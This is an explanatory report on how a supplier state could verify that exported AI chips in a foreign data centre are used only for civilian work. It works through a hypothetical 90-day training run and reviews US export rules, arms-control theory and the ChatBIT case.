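# Verifying that AI training compute in a foreign country is used only for civilian commercial purposes

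## What is promised, and who would have to check it

Advanced AI chips have both civilian and military uses, and a government that controls their export may allow it on the condition that the buyer promises to use them only for civilian, commercial work. The promise matters most when the chips fill a data centre large enough to train a frontier model, an AI system at or near the limit of current capabilities. Two governments then have a stake in it. The supplier state is the country whose export law governs the chips, in practice mostly the United States. The host state is the country where the data centre is located, and foreign inspectors need its consent to enter the building.

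Verification means checking whether the buyer keeps the promise. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts ten methods by what they check: the location of the chips, the identity of the user, or the use. The three methods it rates highly effective all check location. Only two check use, and they are rated low and medium. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgement and have no field test behind them, but the order is plausible, because confirming that a use is civilian requires knowing about people and their plans, which is harder than measuring where a chip is.

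### Why the supplier state cares about a run abroad

A training run is the computation that turns data into weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or adapt it to another task, on other chips and in another country. So if a supplier state loses track of one run for three months, it may never be able to account for the resulting weights.

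Computing power also crosses borders more easily than chips do. Remote access generally means using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, while the hardware stays where it is (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A weapons laboratory could in principle use an intermediary to rent the same machines that a bank rented the month before. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods, issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that data centres in third countries should not become a way round existing restrictions, and that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

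The supplier state thus wants to sell chips and also limit how they are used. Banning sales to whole countries would spare it most of the checking, but would block harmless work along with military work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, point out that US controls on over a dozen countries have this effect. They argue that if someone could reliably verify how exported chips are used, companies could sell more and the controls could still meet their purpose.

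### What happens inside the data centre

During training, software feeds a batch of data through the model, measures the error in the output, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights. A frontier run repeats this, batch after batch, for weeks or months.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives the usual approximation of about 6 FLOP per parameter (roughly, a weight) per token (a word or fragment of one) in the training data. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition in the forward pass through the model. The backward pass, which works out the corrections to the weights, takes about twice as many. A further term covers the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

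*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues on the regulatory role of cloud companies, sets out the hierarchy of the hardware. An accelerator is a chip that performs AI arithmetic quickly; the most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A node is one computer, which may hold several accelerators. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that work on a task together, and a data centre is the building that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. A workload is any single task that the machines carry out, such as a training run.

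The network between the nodes matters nearly as much as the chips, because the nodes exchange results throughout the run. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, scattering a job over randomly chosen nodes on a 512-GPU cluster can slow it by a factor of two to three. Storage systems hold the training data and the copies of the weights that engineers save during training.

### A hypothetical run of 50,000 accelerators

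Suppose that a data centre in a host state holds 50,000 accelerators, each with a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and that a customer uses all of them for a single training run of 90 days at 40% utilisation. This case is hypothetical. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula for the work done:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds × number of accelerators

Ninety days are 90 × 24 × 3,600 = 7,776,000 seconds, so:

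10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 50,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

By the rule of six, that is enough to train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 26 trillion tokens. It is also enough for ten runs a tenth as large, and an outsider cannot tell from the total alone which took place.

The inputs are realistic, though slightly dated. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the number format common in training, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on training safer open models, uses this figure in its own calculations. A commenter from the research group Epoch AI, writing under the forum post *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, says recent large runs frequently last up to 90 days. Epoch AI finds that frontier training times have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.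 A nine-month run on the same chips would triple the total.

Utilisation, the share of the peak rate that goes into the model's own arithmetic, is the least certain number. It tends to fall as a run spreads over more chips, because they then spend more of their time communicating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises aiming above 40%. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56%, but for a run of about five days on 128 chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for a newer model, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. That model was trained on Nvidia's B300, which has a peak of 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so each chip still did slightly more useful work than one in the hypothetical cluster.

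With the other inputs fixed, 21% utilisation gives 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and 56% gives 2.2 × 10^26. This difference can have legal consequences. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted the export of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has since rescinded the rule, but the threshold is still a useful benchmark, and the same chips running for the same 90 days could be above or below it depending on utilisation.

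An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates would face a larger gap. *Deep Ignorance* cites about 80% of peak as the achievable ceiling for an H100 on the matrix multiplications that dominate training. At that rate, the hypothetical cluster would do 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, twice the declared run, which on paper leaves room for a second run of the same size. Real workloads are unlikely to reach that rate, so the true margin is smaller.

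### Who sees what

Seven parties have some view of the hypothetical run, and no two have the same one.

| Party | Part in the run | What it can see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs the accelerators and sells them | Its own orders, serial numbers, the identity keys in the chips | Use after delivery, unless software on the chips reports back |
| Exporter | Ships chips or servers to the buyer | The buyer's papers and declared use, shipping records | What the chips compute |
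| Operator | Runs the data centre | Equipment, billing, power draw, internal network traffic | The tenant's code and data |
| Tenant | Rents the computing power and trains the model | Code, data, weights, its own plans | What later holders do with the weights |
| Host state | Governs the site and controls entry | Whatever it can compel operator and tenant to hand over | Records held abroad |
| Supplier state | Licenses the export | Licence applications, export filings, intelligence, heat and other outward signs | The inside of the building, without consent |
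| Auditor | Examines the site and its records | What the operator shows during a visit | Whatever happens between visits and leaves no record |

The chip maker often knows less than its place in the supply chain suggests. Avellar and Grunewald explain that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. The resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world. Even the operator may be housing machines that belong to someone else, so Greenberg Traurig advises operators to find out who owns and who uses the GPUs in their buildings.

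Once the chips are running, the operator has the best view of anyone except the tenant. *Governing Through the Cloud* ranks the operator's information by depth:

- Customer details, such as names, billing addresses and internet addresses. Operators already collect them, and customers can fake many of them.
- Billing data, meaning which hardware the customer used and for how many hours. A customer can hardly alter these.
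- Power consumption and traffic between nodes. A customer could disguise these, probably at a cost in speed.
- The activity of individual accelerators, which some operators collect.
- The code, the data and the training settings. Operators typically cannot inspect these, by design, because customers pay for confidentiality.

An operator can probably recognise a frontier training run from the middle layers, because it uses tens of thousands of accelerators with fairly constant activity, regular patterns of communication and little traffic with the outside world. Evidence of the model's purpose would appear only in the last layer or in the tenant's correspondence, if it appeared at all.

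Heim and colleagues consider an operator that checks its customers, so when they judge that billing data resist tampering, they mean tampering by the customer. An operator can alter its own records. If the operator and customer are the same company, or both answer to a host state with an interest in the training run, those records come from the suspected party.

Monitoring from outside a data centre gives only coarse information. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), infrared imaging can find undeclared data centres by their heat, and large training runs have a distinctive, sustained power profile. However, power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, or show whether a model is being trained for hospitals or for an army.

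Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS, the exporter, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could do the checking for the supplier state. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, the exporter wants the sale, and no accreditation system for auditors existed in September 2026, when Avellar and Grunewald wrote.

Computer scientists reduce these parties to two roles, a Prover who has to show compliance and a Verifier who checks it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for recording all traffic into and out of a data centre, the Prover is whoever operates the cluster. Baker and colleagues allow the Prover to be a company or a government. Their Verifier has to confirm both that the declared work is what the Prover claims and obeys the rules, and that no undeclared work took place. In the hypothetical case, the tenant and the operator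 are Provers, the supplier state and its auditor are Verifiers, and the host state may side with either.

### Signatures and visits

Avellar and Grunewald use the word "attestation" for two different kinds of evidence. In export compliance it usually means a signed statement, such as a customer's that it plans no military use or an exporter's that it has checked who owns the customer. A signed statement about how the chips will be or have been used is a use certification. It makes the signer answerable for a lie but does not involve examining the chips. Morgan Lewis' *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance* (2026) warns companies against taking false comfort from statements that rest only on a counterparty's signature. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) adds that US authorities are unlikely to accept a customer's certification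 as sufficient where the circumstances point to diversion.

In hardware attestation, the computer-security sense of the term, a device produces a signed report about itself. A modern AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key. On request, the chip returns a report about its identity, its state or the software loaded on it, and signs it with that key. The recipient can check mathematically that the report came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. The recipient therefore doesn't need to trust the person who passes the report on, but must trust the chip maker, who installed the key, and the chip's resistance to tampering. "Workload attestation" covers both senses, since it means any signed statement about what a computation was, whether a person or a device signs it. Even if all 50,000 chips returned genuine reports, the tenant's certification about whom the model is for could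 still be false.

An audit examines the work at one moment, while continuous monitoring runs alongside it. A one-day visit during the hypothetical run would cover about 1% of it. Auditors can check earlier days by reading logs and invoices, but they then depend on records that the operator kept. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. Under the supplier state's November 2026 rule, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the use of their capacity changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

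### The question

For the hypothetical run, what evidence would let the supplier state conclude that these 50,000 accelerators did only civilian and commercial work over these 90 days, given that the host state may not cooperate?

The supplier state can get licence files, export filings and satellite images without the host state's consent. It needs that consent to visit the site, put a sensor on the power supply, interview an engineer or see the tenant's contracts, and the host can refuse at the start or withdraw consent later. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip owner, whose documents could be false. If the host wanted to hide a training run, the supplier state would have to know who could have forged or withheld each piece of evidence.

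## Deciding what "civilian only" must mean before it can be checked

"Civilian use only" is too broad for an inspector to check as it stands. It combines claims about machines, about people, and about what people will do with a model years later. For the hypothetical run of 50,000 accelerators, the promise holds only if six claims are all true.

| Claim | What it means for the hypothetical run | Evidence that could bear on it |
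|---|---|---|
| Location | The 50,000 chips are in the declared building | Serial numbers, site visits, signals from the chips |
| Completeness | The operator has declared all significant computing on those chips | Power and network records, a comparison of declared work with what the chips could have done |
| Identity of the run | The declared 90-day run is the one that took place | Logs, saved copies of the weights, recomputed samples of the training |
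| User | The tenant is the declared company and acts for nobody else | Contracts, payments, ownership records, interviews |
| Purpose | The tenant is training the model for civilian customers | Business plans, correspondence, funding, training data |
| Custody | The weights stay in civilian use afterwards | Access records, licences, later intelligence about who runs the model |

An inspector with enough access to the machines could in principle settle location, completeness and the identity of the run by counting and measuring. The user and the purpose are facts about people, so most of the evidence for them is documents and testimony. Custody of the weights has no end date, because someone could hand over a copy years after the 90-day run.

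One claim can be false even when the evidence for the others is sound. A tenant might train the declared model but also use spare capacity to train a second one, which would make its declaration incomplete. Or it might train exactly what it declared, on the declared chips, for a customer whose name it concealed, which even a complete inspection of the machines would not reveal.

The word "significant" in the completeness claim also needs a number. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Under this standard, verification is good enough if it detects any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. An inspector could therefore ignore small undeclared jobs, as long as they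 can't produce anything of military importance. Mittelsteadt adds that even a method that falls short of the standard can discourage cheating, because the cheat can't be sure of escaping notice.

### How US rules define military use

The supplier state already has legal definitions of "military" to work from. They are in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. Section 744.21, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, counts the following as a "military end use":

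- incorporation of the exported item into something on the US Munitions List, the government's list of arms and military equipment;
- incorporation into goods in certain military categories of the Commerce Department's own control list, those with codes ending in "A018" or in the "600 series";
- any item that "supports or contributes to" the development, production, installation, operation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of such goods.

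A "military end user" is a national army, navy, marine corps, air force or coast guard, the national guard or national police, or a government intelligence or reconnaissance organisation. The term also covers any person or organisation whose work is intended to support a military end use, so it includes private arms manufacturers.

Section 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, separately covers the intelligence branches of armed forces. It defines a "military-intelligence end user" as any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. For China it names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, but its list of organisations is not exhaustive for the countries it covers. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing,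 operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing goods on the same military lists, or incorporating items into them, where the goods are intended to support such an organisation. Section 744.21 covers civilian intelligence agencies.

Both sections depend on what the exporter knows at the time of export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the item is intended, "entirely or in part", for a military end use or end user. The rule can therefore cover a mostly civilian data centre, but not a military use that nobody had planned when the chips were exported. Verifying a promise about use has to cover the period after export as well.

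The prohibitions also apply only to certain countries. Section 744.21 covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela, and section 744.22 covers most of these and others, including Iran and North Korea. Neither section would by itself prohibit Malaysia's army from using chips hosted in Malaysia, for example. A supplier state that wanted "civilian" to exclude the host's army would have to put that in the licence.

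The set of military users can also change. The Affiliates Rule extends restrictions on listed companies, including those on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) Military End-User List, to any company in which they own 50% or more. According to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), BIS suspended the rule worldwide for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade negotiations with China. A subsidiary of a listed arms company could thus lose its restricted status without changing what it does. In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) also proposed restricting support, as well as goods, that US persons provide to military end users, military production and intelligence end users. Under such a rule, an American engineer who helped with a training run could need a licence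 even if no chips were exported.

### Testing the definitions on five models

The table applies the definitions to five kinds of model. A licensing officer could read "supports or contributes to" more broadly or narrowly than it is read here.

| Model | Clearly civilian | Military because of the user | Military because of the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | A bank answers customers' questions | An army drafts letters | A factory writes repair manuals for tanks |
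| Coding model | A software firm writes an accounting program | The national police maintain a database | A contractor writes missile guidance software |
| Satellite-image classifier | An insurer estimates flood damage | A naval reconnaissance unit counts ships | An air force chooses targets for its missiles |
| Weather model | Farmers plan a harvest | A navy runs its own forecasting office | A civilian office plans routes for bombers |
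| Shop's recommendation system | An online shop ranks shoes | An army-run shop ranks boots | Hard to think of one |

Definitions based on the user cover a lot of harmless work. A national police force that uses a language model to record bicycle thefts is a military end user under section 744.21, and so is an army that runs a shop. But these cases are the easiest to check, because an inspector only has to establish who the customer is.

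The cases that depend on use are harder because the exported item is a chip. Suppose the chip trains a model that helps a technician write a manual, which a mechanic then uses to repair a tank. Section 744.21 doesn't specify how many steps may lie between the item and the weapon, so it is unclear whether the chip would "support or contribute to" the repair. The training run is civilian on a narrow reading unless the tenant is building something military, but on a broad reading almost any general-purpose model becomes military once an arms company subscribes to it.

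The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) settles part of this question for exports of certain chips to China and Macau. It adopts the definitions in both sections and applies them to remote access to the chips. If the recipient rents out computing power, the licence applicant must also verify that the recipient will not give a prohibited party remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. An arms company in China could then not rent computing power in the data centre or subscribe to a model trained there. Verifiers would therefore have to check a list of subscribers, which can change daily, rather than a building.

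### Why the computation does not reveal the purpose

Suppose that an inspector could see everything the 50,000 accelerators did. There is still a general argument that this would not reveal whether the purpose was civilian:

1. The code, the data, the settings and the hardware determine what a training run computes.
2. For a general-purpose model, a developer with civilian customers in mind and a developer with military customers in mind can choose the same code, data, settings and hardware.
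3. Two runs can therefore be identical in every operation and have different purposes.
4. Identical runs give identical measurements, however good the instruments are.
5. So measurements of the computation alone can't always show which purpose the developer had.

Steps 1 and 4 are hard to dispute, and steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so the argument depends on step 2. Step 2 is plausible for large language models because armies and companies want many of the same abilities from them, such as summarising documents, translating, writing software and answering questions about long records. A developer gets those abilities by training on a very broad collection of text and code, and someone building a model for military staff work would have good reason to start with the same collection.

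But step 2 is only the claim that the two developers *can* make the same choices. A military developer may choose differently because it is careless or needs an ability that general data don't provide. By this argument, the computation alone can't guarantee a civilian purpose, but it may still reveal some military runs.

### When a run does give itself away

Training data are the most likely evidence to reveal a military purpose. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled images of tanks and missile launchers has an obvious military use, as does a model trained on sonar recordings of submarines. Inspectors still need to know the subject to interpret the data. A collection of ship photographs could belong to a port authority, a fisheries agency or a navy, and an inspector may learn more from the labels than from the pictures.

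Some workloads are also too narrow to be of much use elsewhere. A shop's recommendation system learns from purchases and clicks to rank the shop's own goods, so an inspector who recognises the workload almost knows its purpose. An inspector could easily recognise a weather model from decades of temperature, pressure and wind records, but would still not know whether the forecasts were for farmers or for bombers. Recognising a workload is therefore enough to establish its purpose only if nearly everyone who wants that kind of model wants it for the same reason.

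Military tenants and military funding are often better evidence of purpose than anything in the data. If an army's research institute rents the cluster, or a defence ministry pays for it, the claim of civilian use is doubtful whatever the code looks like. This evidence comes from contracts and bank records rather than from the computation itself, so an inspector trying to establish purpose should spend more time on the tenant's paperwork than on its chips.

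Bayes' rule shows how much a telltale sign is worth:

odds of a military purpose after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if military ÷ chance of the evidence if civilian)

If military and civilian runs look the same, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. In an example with invented numbers, an inspector initially thinks a run has a 10% chance of having a military purpose, or odds of 1 to 9. Weapons-related images appear in the training data of 30% of military runs and 1% of civilian ones. If the inspector finds such images, the fraction is 0.30 ÷ 0.01, or 30, and the probability rises from 10% to about 77%. If the inspector finds none, the fraction is 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71, and the probability falls only to about 7%.

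A search of the data can thus provide strong evidence of a military run, but a clean result is only weak evidence of a civilian one, and weaker still once tenants know what inspectors look for. A tenant could leave the weapons images out of the main run and add them afterwards on other machines, since adapting a finished model takes relatively little computing. The 30% in the formula would then drop towards 1%, and a clean search would be almost no evidence that the run was civilian.

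### Civilian models in military hands

The best-known case of this kind involves Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes for others to download. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, described a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers built a model called ChatBIT by adapting the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for intelligence work and operational decisions, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms of use prohibited military applications, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them on people who had downloaded the weights.

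We can learn very little about the original training run from ChatBIT. Meta trained Llama 2 to release it, and nothing in the report suggests that it had the PLA in mind. An inspector who watched the whole run and read all of Meta's correspondence would have been correct to find a civilian purpose. The failure was in custody of the weights, which Meta gave up as soon as it published them. The case also doesn't show that the Chinese military used ChatBIT in the field, since the researchers did not say whether it had entered service.

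The ChatBIT case bears on how small a "significant" run can be. Meta trained the Llama 2 models on about 2 trillion tokens, so by the rule of six the 13-billion-parameter version took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the hypothetical run. At the same 40% utilisation, the hypothetical cluster could do it in a little over two hours. Llama 2 is an old model and ChatBIT may have been of little military value, but PLA researchers thought a model of that size worth adapting. An inspector who ignored undeclared jobs smaller than 1% of the main run would miss a run of this size, which is about a tenth of that threshold.

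Permission to use a model can also change after the training run. In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* that Meta was making Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors. He gave the example of Oracle, which was using Llama to process aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. The announcement did not change the model's weights. If a foreign developer made the same decision about a model trained on exported chips, the supplier state might object strongly, but the records of the training run would be unchanged.

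Openly released models pose a problem for any literal version of "civilian only" because anyone can download them, including armies. Under the January 2026 rule, an applicant whose customer rents out the chips must verify that the customer will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed end users, or without authorisation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Read literally, this would stop a developer from publishing its weights unless BIS agreed. A supplier state that accepts open release must give up the custody claim and say so in the licence.

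### What arms-control theory predicts

Political scientists encountered the difficulties of telling military uses from civilian ones and getting close enough to check before anyone proposed inspecting AI data centres. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states manage to limit some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. Their answer depends on how easily an observer can distinguish the military use from the civilian use, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces.

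If a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also deeply integrated, looking closely exposes other things, such as trade secrets and unrelated military capabilities. Vaynman and Volpe argue that agreements are least likely when both conditions hold. A large training run for a general-purpose model seems to meet both. The computation looks the same for either purpose, and the data centre may serve banks and hospitals as well as the tenant under suspicion.

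Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why even a state that would keep its promise may reject close inspection. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance, but the same information may help a rival to attack or gain an advantage. An agreement is possible only if the least access that would satisfy the inspecting side is no more than the inspected side can tolerate. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the competition between great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

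Information that a host state would find dangerous to reveal would include the tenant's code and weights, the building's security arrangements, and the identities of other customers. A host could refuse to show these to foreign inspectors even if it had no military training run to hide, so its refusal would be poor evidence of cheating.

Mittelsteadt accepts the trade-off but argues that it can be eased, because inspectors can learn something useful without seeing all of a system. He proposes dividing a system such as a military drone into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. To check that a human controls the use of force, inspectors would examine the subsystem that releases weapons and trace where its commands come from. If commands could come from a quarantine zone, inspectors would assume that an AI might be sending them. This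 approach lowers *m*, as defined above.

The idea applies only partly to a data centre. An operator could let inspectors examine the racks, chip inventory and power supply while keeping the tenant's code and weights closed, which would help with location and, to some extent, completeness. But while a drone has a particular component that fires the weapon, no component of a data centre shows what a training run is for. Restricting inspectors to certain rooms or records doesn't help if nobody knows which ones would settle the question.

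Mauricio Baker, first author of the RAND working paper on verification, is more optimistic. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), he concludes that the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. This depends on substantial preparation, including methods for checking hardware without exposing secrets, which would raise *M*. His optimism applies mainly to rules about what large numbers of chips compute, so it is less reassuring to a supplier state that wants to know the purpose of the computation.

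The supplier state is also in a better position under an export licence than under an arms treaty. Parties to a treaty usually give up similar things, whereas under a licence the host receives valuable chips in return for some loss of secrecy, and can expect more chips if the first arrangement works. A host that would reject intrusive inspection in a treaty might therefore accept it as a condition of sale, though it may become less willing once the chips have arrived.

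### Naming users and prohibitions

The supplier state can lower *m* by asking for less than proof of a civilian purpose. It can replace the general promise with narrower ones that an inspector could disprove by checking a specific record.

| General promise | Narrower promise | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No military users | No access for organisations on an attached list, or for companies they own | An unlisted company acts for a listed one |
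| Civilian purpose | No funding from listed bodies, and no training on listed kinds of data, such as sonar recordings of submarines | The tenant sells a general-purpose model to an army later |
| No other work | A declaration of every job above a stated number of FLOP | The tenant splits a large job into small ones |
| Weights stay in civilian use | No copy leaves a named set of holders without notice | Someone copies the weights secretly |

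US rules already contain both kinds of promise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule requires the applicant to confirm that the chips are not for a military end use, which is a claim about purpose. It also requires a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An official can check that list against company registers, and an auditor can check it against the operator's accounts. However, the certification does not require the applicant to describe the training runs or account for all the computing that the chips do.

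The November 2026 rule on remote access relies much less on purpose. According to National Law Review, it depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and on whether the data centre provides such customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of computing power. Each accelerator in the hypothetical cluster would count for about 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 of its 50,000 chips. Purpose still matters for an exemption for shops' recommendation systems, which, according to Holland & Knight, covers only tools used exclusively for that task.

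Military buyers can stay off lists. FedScoop's *Experts see challenges, opportunities for restricting Chinese military access to AI chips* describes an earlier CSET study that identified 97 individual AI chips in the PLA's public purchase records. Nearly all were designed by Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi, and the researchers noted that the American companies might not have known where their products were going. Section 744.21 states that its list of military end users is not exhaustive within the countries it covers, so exporters must still judge unlisted customers for themselves.

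A licence could therefore keep the general prohibition alongside the specific ones. Inspectors would use their visits to check the named users, the declared jobs and who holds the weights. The general prohibition would give the supplier state legal grounds to act if a defector, an intercepted message or a published paper later revealed a military use that inspections had missed.

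## What export rules and licences now make the parties certify

Two American rules from 2026 determine most of what companies have to sign before advanced AI chips go abroad. The January rule covers sales of one class of chip to China and Macau. The November rule covers data centres outside the United States that provide computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. Both rules are public, but individual licences may add stricter terms that outsiders rarely see, because US export law generally keeps licence applications confidential.

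### Selling H200s to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export some chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The presumption of denial still applies if the applicant doesn't provide the required certifications, or if a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre in a third country.

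Suppose the hypothetical cluster were in China and had 50,000 H200s. Some of the certifications would concern American supply. For example, the total computing power of the H200s sent to China and Macau could be at most half of what US customers had received, so US sales would have to be at least 100,000 chips. The table lists the certifications about security and use, and who would know whether each is true.

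| What the applicant certifies or submits | Who would know |
|---|---|
| The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses | The tenant |
| No military user or company on certain US restricted lists will get remote access | The operator, if its tenants are honest |
| A description of how the data centre screens its customers | The operator |
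| A list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran | The operator |
| Nobody will pass weights to undisclosed users without permission from BIS | Whoever holds the weights |
| A description of the site's physical security | The operator |
| The chips perform as the application states | The chip maker and a testing laboratory |

The applicant is typically the exporter, but someone else has the knowledge needed for most of these rows. The rule allows for this. The applicant "confirms" that the use is not military, but it only "obtains" a description of the customer screening, and it may verify the limits on weights through the company that receives the chips. An exporter in the United States may therefore sign on the basis of a letter from a data centre in China, which in turn relied on what its tenants said. If a tenant lies, everyone who signs afterwards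 may certify something false in good faith.

The rule sets a condition on the weights but does not require a log of copies, a list of who holds them, or an inspection to support it. A tenant that kept its promise would therefore have no standard way to prove that it had.

BIS says that it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using "any methods it deems appropriate". These methods could include site visits, requests for invoices, or signals from the chips themselves. But BIS gains no right of entry in China, because the certification is signed by the applicant rather than the Chinese government. The rule also doesn't specify how often BIS will check, how many data centres it will sample, or which records an operator must keep ready. BIS can choose which elements are "relevant", so it could comply by checking only the sales figures and not how the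 chips are used.

BIS expects about 100 additional applications a year, adding 28.3 hours of work on the standard application form, or about 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but it would not be enough to find out what a tenant plans to do with 50,000 chips.

### What the independent laboratory tests

The January rule requires an independent check before export, but only of the hardware. A laboratory must confirm the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, connection speed to other chips, and the amount of memory packaged with them. It may test a representative sample it chooses instead of every chip.

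To count as independent, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee, and no company from an arms-embargoed country may control it. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and exporters that rely on it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

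The test makes it harder for an exporter to ship a more powerful chip under the name of a permitted one. It would also help later inspectors, who need a reliable figure for the chips' peak rate to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. But a chip that passes can train a shop's recommendation system or a military targeting model equally well. The rule provides no laboratory or similar body to check the claims about use, so the data centre itself describes its screening and names its remote users.

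### The November rule on remote access

The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding even though BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of TPP to covered companies. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is so. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

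A chip's TPP is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Newer chips have higher TPPs, so it takes fewer of them to exceed the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the number at 758 for H100s or H200s, 334 for B200s and 223 for B300s. The number will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

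The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not how long the customer can use it. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. This is 1.5% of the hypothetical run, but about fifteen times what Meta needed to train the model that Chinese military researchers turned into ChatBIT. A customer that kept the chips for a year would perform four times as much and still be below the threshold.

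The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work as a single pool, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings. It also covers customers that act for others. According to Holland & Knight, BIS includes cases in which a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a company from a restricted one, takes part in such training, or provides that company with models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may therefore need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity, which existing contracts may not let them find out.

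BIS also maintains that a rule in force since 2023 already required a licence for chips exported on behalf of a company from a restricted country. In its view, this includes chips for a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than 50% of the total computing power. A data centre that rents 300 of its 400 H100s to a Chinese company would be well below 12 million TPP but over the 50% limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

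### Duties that continue after delivery

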